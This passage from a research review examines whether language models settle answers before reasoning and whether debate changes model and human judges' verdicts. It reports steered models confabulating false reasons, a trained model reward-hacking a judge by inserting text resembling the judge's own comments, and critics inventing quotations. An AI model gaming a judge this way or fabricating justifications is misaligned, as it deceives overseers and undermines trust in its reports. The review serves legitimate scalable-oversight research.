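| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
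| Does this follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms and social questions, the probes predicted nearly every answer, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach those answers. The smallest model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, including the mistakes, so the probes weren't just detecting the correct answer.

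That experiment used ordinary instruction-following models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are trained to write at length before they answer. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool in response to a request. On two sets of requests, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written a word. Predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed its decision or the early probe was wrong.

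### Changing the answer from inside

A signal can predict an answer without causing it. To test for causation, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. If $h$ is the list of numbers at one layer, steering replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no.

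Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along a random direction of the same size, for every model and task. Random steering also changed answers, about half of them at high strengths, probably because the model could no longer reason and was guessing. The relevant measure is therefore the difference between the two rates, which was largest in the bigger models.

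Esakkiraja and colleagues steered 100 decisions in each direction for each model and set of requests. At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of the decisions (the paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%).

| Model and requests | Tool calls that steering stopped | Tool calls that steering caused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
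| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions. This is good evidence that the direction being tested is related to calling tools. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before reasoning, because both groups of researchers kept steering while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering may have acted directly on the words of the final answer. A better test would alter the model's activity only before it starts reasoning.

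One comparison suggests that the reasoning affects the decision. Steering caused tool calls in 62% of the When2Call cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but in only 29% when it answered without reasoning. If the reasoning only explained a decision already made, removing it shouldn't make the decision so much harder to change. Steering may work partly by changing the reasoning, which then changes the decision, or it may have more effect when it acts on a longer text.

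When Cox and colleagues tried steering a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, it changed hardly any more answers than a random push did, even for anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer with an AUC above 0.9. The experiment gave no sign that the early signal controlled this model's answers.

### The reasons that follow

In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, steering made a model accept an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi, and the model supported this answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from the stated reasons but at least one reason is false. In other cases the reasons were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

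Coherent rationalisations like the one about Messi were a minority. Cox and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind the wrong answers that steering produced, then drew a random sample of 200 to check its consistency. In that sample, the first classification labelled 47 as confabulation, meaning false reasons that supported the conclusion, and 40 as true reasons with a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 108 had both false reasons and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The other five were labelled sound, which must be a mistake because their answers were wrong. The incoherent cases became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of them probably reflect damage to the model rather than rationalisation.

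The tool-calling experiment produced clearer rationalisations, at least when steering pushed the model to call a tool. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other models compared the steered and unsteered responses. In the 58 When2Call cases where steering made Qwen call a tool and the two judges agreed, they found invented facts or intentions in 53. When steering stopped a call, the reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant (18 of 27 cases).

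A model that justifies an answer researchers have forced on it may not treat its own answers the same way. Reasoning that omits the cause of an answer can also help produce that answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted Turpin's method by adding cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X" and tracked the probability of the final answer throughout the reasoning. In some models, reasoning that never mentioned the cue still steadily raised the probability of the cued answer. These models hadn't settled on the answer before they began reasoning, even though their explanations were misleading.

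### What a probe picks up

An answer can be predictable before the model has chosen it. If someone types 7 × 8 into a calculator but hasn't pressed the equals key, its memory holds everything you need to predict 56, although it hasn't calculated anything. Researchers use simple probes partly because such probes are unlikely to do the calculation themselves. But a simple probe can still pick up features of the question that usually lead to one answer.

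On Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the correct ones in every model. An answer can therefore be predictable without the model being committed to it. By this report's definition, the models were not ratifying an early verdict, because different arguments would have changed the outcome.

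A weak probe also doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the answer. On the logic questions, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.69, but removing that model's reasoning changed none of the 50 answers tested. The model could evidently reach those answers without writing out any reasoning, even though the probe couldn't predict them well at the colon. All 50 answers were correct, though, so they may have been to easier questions.

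The probe may also be detecting something other than an answer. When Cox and colleagues translated their directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than labels such as yes or no. They think it is reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer if it settles the question in context. That seems fair for anachronisms, where recognising an impossible detail is most of the task. It is less convincing for tool calls, because some When2Call requests come with no tools, and a probe could predict those decisions well by detecting the empty list.

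In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a single question, in which a user who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six. Letting it reason at length made little difference, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with extended reasoning.

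Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before the model made its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated prompts. But it also answered "walk" in five of six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. If so, the oracle detected an early verdict that could still change. The oracle may instead have been responding to the prompt's subject, a very short trip, and the unrelated prompts can't rule that out. Its answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the recommendation was already in the text, the oracle identified it in 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question and in 11 when asked to choose between "walk"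 and "drive".

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe placed shortly before a model mentions a possible answer may be detecting the coming mention rather than a decision. A model about to write "it could be B" may reject B in the next sentence. The paper recommends training a second probe to predict the next mention, and checking that the signal for the final answer remains after comparison with it. No one has yet tested whether this problem affects earlier experiments.

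Easy questions can also inflate probe results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured how well internal activity predicts whether an answer will be correct, rather than what the answer will be. The apparent benefit of using internal activity was about three times as large when the baseline ignored question difficulty. A probe that detects easy questions can therefore appear to detect information inside the model about its own answer.

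### A decision that becomes readable late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a case where a model did not seem to have decided in advance. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to choose whether to speak or stay silent, for instance after someone misstated a fact. To see how much a probe could learn from the topic alone, they trained a comparison classifier on the words of the conversation, without access to the model. They also compared only conversations of the same type, so that a probe couldn't succeed by telling the types apart.

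| Point in the reasoning | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.63 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.98 |

For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe did no better than the comparison classifier, within the margin of error. Then its score rose to nearly 1. Probing a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning gave an AUC of 0.997 at the prompt, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

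Before it began reasoning, the model already represented the type of conversation. A probe picked the right type out of five about half the time, compared with a fifth by chance, and this signal weakened as the reasoning went on. The model seems to have registered what kind of situation it was in before it had settled what to do. Without a text-only comparison, a researcher could easily mistake this representation of the situation for an early decision.

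The final score may overstate how suddenly the decision formed, because by the end the model has often written something close to its conclusion, and the probe may be detecting that text. The test also covered only 196 examples and four points in the reasoning. Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal, beyond what could be read from the text, when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

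The model's behaviour is independent evidence that it decides late. Without reasoning, the untrained model chose to speak almost every time, including in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke in 23% of those cases, though it also missed far more chances to help. Disrupting the reasoning was itself enough to push the model back towards speaking, so Mendi and Bent tested whether the content mattered by comparing half of the original reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The real reasoning brought the decisions modestly closer to those the model made after reasoning in full, which suggests that the content made some difference.

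### Easy questions and hard ones

These results fit together better if pre-commitment depends on how much work a question requires. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The MMLU questions mostly test recall, while the GPQA-Diamond questions require several steps of graduate-level science. At each stage of the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and having another model read the text so far.

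On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers revealed the final choice long before the text did. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together, as you would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

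Even on MMLU, some reasoning changed the outcome. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer based on Python 2, then accounted for the difference between the versions, and the probe's reading changed too. Moments of doubt or sudden realisation were about half as frequent per step in MMLU responses where the probe was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty, although they found that neither the change in the text nor the change inside the model consistently came first.

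Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where an answer settles. They stopped three reasoning models after every sentence, made them answer, and recorded their confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS 20B, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the questions, and only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's. After the jump, the models' reasoning still included hedging and checking, but their answers hardly ever changed.

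This doesn't show that the models had chosen before they began reasoning. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their method couldn't find an answer that was right from the start. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS often settled on one or more wrong guesses and then revised them.

Text after the boundary isn't always inert, either. On hard maths problems, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning and checked whether the answer survived.

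| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived changes up to the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text mattered much more than the later text, which usually didn't contradict it. But altering half the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of answers, so the models could respond to that text if it contradicted what came before.

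Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues removed questions that needed no reasoning, while Boppana and colleagues included many that a large model could answer from memory.

Whether a model has already chosen its answer also depends on its training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on common-sense and analytical questions, where reasoning tends to add little accuracy. Instruction-following models changed 25% of their first answers and reasoning models 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, changed 65%, and their final answer often became likely only near the end of the reasoning. *Better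 Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) also tested whether a distilled model chose its answers to medical questions in advance. If it did, the final answer should be likely from the start, lock in early and never become much less likely during the reasoning. The results ruled out this simple account.

An unchanged answer can still result from real reasoning, since a model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also checked whether the answer's probability changed during the reasoning. For instruction-following models it mostly stayed flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA.

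### Strong beliefs and weak ones

People show confirmation bias when they look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They treated the probabilities a model gives to the options without reasoning as its initial belief. To measure the strength of that belief, they used normalised entropy. For $n$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, this is

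$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 1. One that puts 97% on a single option and 1% on each of the others scores about 0.12.

When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question before reasoning, it usually stayed right or stayed wrong afterwards. Its reasoning was also shorter and focused more on explaining that answer than on why the others were wrong. Weaker preferences changed more often. This may help explain why reasoning raised another model, OLMo2-7B, from 24% to 53% on algebra problems, while Mistral's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 71% to 69%.

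The pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, but Wan and colleagues measured only correlations. A model that knows an answer has less to work out and less reason to discuss alternatives. The confidently wrong cases are more worrying because reasoning failed to correct the mistake, but a model that lacks a fact can't supply it by reasoning, however open it is to changing its answer. To separate bias from ignorance, researchers could give a model equally strong evidence against beliefs it holds with different levels of confidence and compare how much each belief changes.

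### Whether models correct themselves when they check

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "let me check", and continue without being prompted. This self-review could guard against a hasty first answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied it in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 responses per model. The study used another model to find every point where a response reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next.

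More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures slightly understate the value of self-review. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems at the first attempt, checks every answer three times, and corrects two of its 20 mistakes. Fewer than 1% of its 300 checks are corrections, but it has fixed a tenth of its errors. Most of the other checks confirmed right answers, as they should. The test also starts only after the first answer, so it misses mistakes that the model catches before then.

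The more serious problem is that the models checked their answers more on easy problems, where the first answer was usually right, than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues cut the generated text by 24.5% by stopping the checking early, which lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

Checking may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on worked solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to as many as the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest solutions were about four points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from correcting them afterwards.

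## Whether argument moves the judge in a two-sided debate

In a judged debate, the experimenter usually assigns the debaters their answers, and only the judge is supposed to be open to persuasion. The early verdict that the debate might ratify is therefore the answer the judge would have given after seeing only the question.

Testing for ratification requires a verdict before the debate, one after it, and one after a session with a single adviser. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the single-adviser session, which they called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The consultant argues for one of two answers, the correct one half the time, and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary users are in a similar position when they review one model's answer. A judge that believed whatever it heard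 would be right only 50% of the time after consultancy. In a debate, it hears both answers defended, so it needs some other basis for choosing.

The verdicts before and after the debate should come from the same judge, because average accuracy doesn't show how many verdicts changed. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the debate may have corrected 10% of the verdicts and made none wrong, or corrected 25% and made 15% wrong. The judge changed its verdict in 10% of cases in the first scenario and 40% in the second.

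### Judges with no verdict to ratify

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short, verified quotations, but the judge couldn't read the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after human consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to show which worked better.

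The judges recorded their probabilities before the first speech, but in 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%. The experiment therefore shows that argument can inform an undecided judge. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test judges with strong opinions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with language models as debaters.

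| Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The "no adviser" figures come from a separate condition, so they don't show how many judges changed their verdicts. The models' 48% is no better than guessing between two options, so they too had little basis for an early verdict that debate could ratify.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued before judges that were either weaker models or copies of itself. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but its advantage over letting the judge answer directly depended on whether the judge had the same information as the debaters. When only the debaters could read an article,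 debate helped every judge except the weakest. When everyone had the same text, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate after a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

The direct answers again came from a separate baseline, so the results don't show individual changes of verdict. One side result suggests that judges can give too much weight to their own view. Writing out their reasoning before the verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that weaker judges who worked out their own reasoning then disregarded better reasoning from the debaters.

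### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already had views on COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed disputed claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o either argued both sides or acted as a consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate or consultation.

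Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which people tend to have weaker views. One question asks whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft has ever worked will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated such questions before 92 people, who each judged one debate. Another 80 people questioned a consultant. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges.

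The table shows how verdicts changed, as shares of all verdicts. The corrected and spoiled shares for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from their reported accuracies and rates of changed answers.

| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate (Rahman) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| People, consultancy (Rahman) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% |
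| People, debate (Carro) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| People, consultancy (Carro) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate (Carro) | 85.3% | 78.9% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy (Carro) | 84.4% | 76.6% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

In both experiments, about a quarter of the human judges' verdicts changed after a debate, mostly for the better. Debate corrected fewer than half of the initially wrong verdicts, about 45% in the COVID-19 experiment and 35% in the other.

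Consultancy changed 43% of verdicts and debate changed 37%. Both corrected about the same number of wrong verdicts, but consultancy turned far more right verdicts wrong. So adding an opponent helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Rahman and colleagues found that when a consultant argued unopposed for a wrong answer, judges who had started out right gave in 51% of the time.

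Confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who started with a wrong verdict, debate changed the minds of 62% of those who were less than 40% sure and 33% of those who were at least 70% sure.

Neither experiment had a reflection control, so some of the changes may have come from further thought rather than the arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group's accuracy also started below 50%, so random switching alone could have raised it. If a quarter of those judges had switched at random, accuracy would have risen by about four points. It rose by 16, so random switching is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

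### When the judge is a model

Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both protocols, though the fall after debate could be due to chance. It had already answered most questions correctly, so debate had more correct answers to overturn than errors to fix. Other models' results varied, with GPT-5.2 improving from 85% to 90% and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%.

To get model judges with wrong opinions, Carro and colleagues put a true or false general belief into their instructions. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

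| Assigned belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

A single adviser arguing the opposing side moved Claude away from its assigned belief, whether that belief was true or false. After a two-sided debate, Claude ended slightly closer to the belief in both cases, but these shifts were small enough to be chance. They were larger when the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated. A judge that hears both sides may be able to pick out the arguments that suit it, which it can't do if it hears only the opposing side.

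This apparent ratification may only reflect the judges' instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Not every model behaved this way, either. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On code and logic problems, they had one model defend a solution and another criticise it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken.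 The study compared protocols, so it doesn't show how many verdicts changed. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they report improvement in pairings such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and think the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

### Judges who confer after the debate

Some of Carro and colleagues' human judges discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion left accuracy almost unchanged at 62% but raised the judges' average confidence in their verdicts from 66 to 71 out of 100.

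When panels of three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, and 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Panels of mixed models with different personas did better. Those with seven members improved from 58% to 64% during discussion, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

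Taking a majority vote of judges' separate verdicts avoids the problem. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges into threes, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it.

### The last speaker and the surest speaker

A judge's verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the arguments, so a high rate of changed verdicts doesn't show that the arguments persuaded it. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time before reading a debate, then always sides with whoever spoke last. If the speaking order is random, half of its verdicts will change. It will correct 20% of all its verdicts and make another 30% wrong, so its accuracy will fall to 50%.

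Model judges do have biases of this kind. Khan and colleagues found them strong enough that they had every debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges often favoured one position, and more so in debate than in other protocols. Swapping the order didn't remove the preference or change average accuracy, so they consider it enough to randomise the order. Randomising keeps the bias from skewing a comparison of averages, but a single verdict may still depend on who went first.

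The second speaker may also have a real advantage if it can answer the first but the first can't reply. Carro and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that this arrangement biases judges towards the second speaker, so they had both debaters write each round at the same time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared taking turns with writing simultaneously and found no significant difference.

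Debaters' own confidence is an even worse guide to who is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models during a debate how likely they were to win.

| Debaters | At the opening | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so two well-calibrated debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning would average 50%. Instead, both sides tended to become more confident as they heard the case against them.

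The debaters' growing confidence makes some designs risky, but it doesn't show that debate has failed, since debaters aren't supposed to be open to persuasion. If a debate ends only when one side resigns, as in the vacation example, debaters that grow surer each round may never finish. A judge that takes their confidence as a sign of knowledge will be misled.

### Whether truth has the advantage

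Consultancy changed more verdicts than debate but did not make people more accurate, so a judge's willingness to change its verdict is not good in itself. If false arguments persuade a judge as easily as true ones, a stubborn judge with a decent first guess would do better.

Irving and colleagues reply that, against a capable opponent, lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is an assumption about judges as well as debaters, because the judge has to recognise the refutation. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) treat it as an assumption that may hold only under some conditions, and propose a mathematical framework for studying it.

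Khan and colleagues found some of the best evidence that argument moves the judge. They made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, and judges became more accurate. When consultants became more persuasive in the same way, judges became less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a similar result for debaters trained through self-play. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that arguing for the right answer was an advantage, but on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

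Even without an opponent, consultants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were more persuasive when they had the right answer. Those with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while those with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right.

Part of this advantage may come from models being poor liars. Developers train them to be honest. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant defending a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it was defending a right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an effect consistent with this explanation. If sincerity persuades, a model that believes a false claim will have the advantage when it argues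 for that claim.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues came close to testing whether argument moves the judge by looking at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancy, where the model had no opponent, judges were just as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught the mistake much more often, though they also rejected somewhat more right answers.

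The evidence is also limited to settings where the judge can check something. Khan and colleagues let debaters support their claims with verified quotations. They say that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

The hardest test is to train models to win, since training rewards whatever moves the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker judge that its answers to maths problems were right. They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, but didn't record its view before it read a critique. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model had learned tricks such as inserting text that looked like the judge's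 own comments. When a second copy of the model learned to criticise the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak.

This worked only because critiques had a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply made that judge more reliable, as the theory would predict. Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters had no such training, found no measurable benefit from rebuttals.

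In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. A critic could learn to classify solutions accurately when trained only to do that, but the critic that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. The researchers suggest this may be because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

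## How to measure real updating

A judge that changes its verdict after a debate may have followed the better argument, the last speaker or the longest critique, and comparing its verdicts before and after doesn't show which. Answers in a multi-agent debate are just as ambiguous, whether or not they change. No single test resolves this, but each test below rules out a particular alternative explanation.

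### Changes beyond the reflection control

An evaluator can start by subtracting the share of answers that change in a reflection control from the share that change in the debate.

Hao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-Plus showed that this difference can hide agents that switched to a peer's answer, so the evaluator should follow each agent through both conditions. Running the control twice also shows how often agents switch by chance.

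This test can be run without access to model internals or known answers. A large excess shows that the peers' messages had an effect, but not whether that effect came from their arguments or from conformity.

### Corrections against new errors

Agents may also change their answers without getting closer to the truth. If the right answers are known, the evaluator can count corrections and new errors. The evaluator should report corrections as a share of the answers that started out wrong and new errors as a share of those that started out right, because only those answers could have changed in that way.

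In Hao and colleagues' adjusted comparison, 33% of wrong agents with a correct peer switched to the right answer when they saw only their peers' answers, and 40% did when they also saw the peers' reasons. The share of right agents that switched to a wrong answer also rose, from 24% to 32%. Adding reasons made agents more likely to switch in both directions, and the gap between the two rates barely changed.

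A good balance can still mislead. If most peers are right, an agent that simply copies them will make more corrections than errors.

### Swapping the argument

To find out whether the content of an argument matters, the evaluator has to change the argument and keep everything else the same. In one run, a peer supports an answer with a sound argument. In the other, the peer supports the same answer with a text of equal length that adds no evidence, perhaps because it only restates the question. If $s$ is the share of agents that switch to the peer's answer, evidence sensitivity is

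$$E = s_{\text{sound}} - s_{\text{empty}}$$

An agent that responds only to the peer's answer or the length of the message will switch equally often in both runs, so $E$ will be close to zero. Comparing the runs is the most direct test of whether a change depends on the content of the arguments.

The two messages must also name the same author. Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without altering the text. This raised the log-odds of the answer in that text by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the log-odds by about 0.03 at most.

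Existing experiments only approximate this test. Hao and colleagues compared vague and specific reasoning but didn't match the two for length, and they used only wrong answers. In about half the cases, the prompt also attributed to the agent an earlier answer it hadn't given. Qian matched the length, but with neutral filler instead of a message that disagrees without giving evidence.

Two versions of the message aren't enough, because a model may respond to anything that resembles evidence. Plausible but wrong reasoning persuaded all three of Hao and colleagues' models more often than vague text did. The evaluator should add a third version, a flawed argument of equal length for the same answer. If agents follow the flawed argument as often as the sound one, they are responding to the content without judging it well.

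A low $E$ can mislead too. The agent may have already considered the argument, which is likely when its peers are copies of the same model. Or it may switch so often for the empty text that a sound argument can't raise the rate much. The test requires someone to write or check the arguments, but it doesn't always require a known answer, since people can sometimes agree that an argument is sound while disagreeing about the conclusion.

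### Answers before the reasoning and after the consensus

To test whether an agent's written reasoning only elaborates a choice it has already made, an evaluator can force an answer before it writes any reasoning, as Batra and colleagues did. This requires an open model, or a service that returns probabilities and lets the caller start the model's reply.

Agents may change their answers on different questions in debate and in reflection, so Batra and colleagues also compared the two on only the questions where answers changed in both. The new answer could still be read early more often in debate than in reflection, by 41 points for Qwen, 16 for Llama and 36 for Gemma. But an early answer may be a response to a good argument the agent has just read, which an argument swap can check.

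The evaluator detects compliance by asking each agent again in private after the group has agreed. Hao and colleagues credit Baltaji and colleagues (2024) with using private answers before and after a discussion to separate conformity from opinions that drift on their own.

An evaluator can question a model privately with only ordinary access to it, and this works on matters of opinion. Because some models stick to an earlier answer mainly when they can see it, the evaluator should ask both with that answer visible and with it hidden. If the model's private answer matches the group's answer, the model was not merely complying in public, but it may still have conformed.

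### What the first votes predict

To test whether discussion adds anything to the votes that precede it, an evaluator can apply a majority rule or a social decision scheme to the initial answers and compare the predicted results with the actual ones. *Process gains in group decision making* proposes another baseline, the average quality of members' decisions before they talk.

If predictions based on the initial answers fail, answers changed during the discussion, though perhaps at random. If the predictions succeed, the discussion may have had no effect, or, as with juries, the evidence may have produced both the first majority and the final answer. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need a task where the evidence as a whole contradicts the first majority.

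### Hidden profiles

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that every group member has favour a wrong answer. Each member also has private facts that reveal the right answer when the group combines them.

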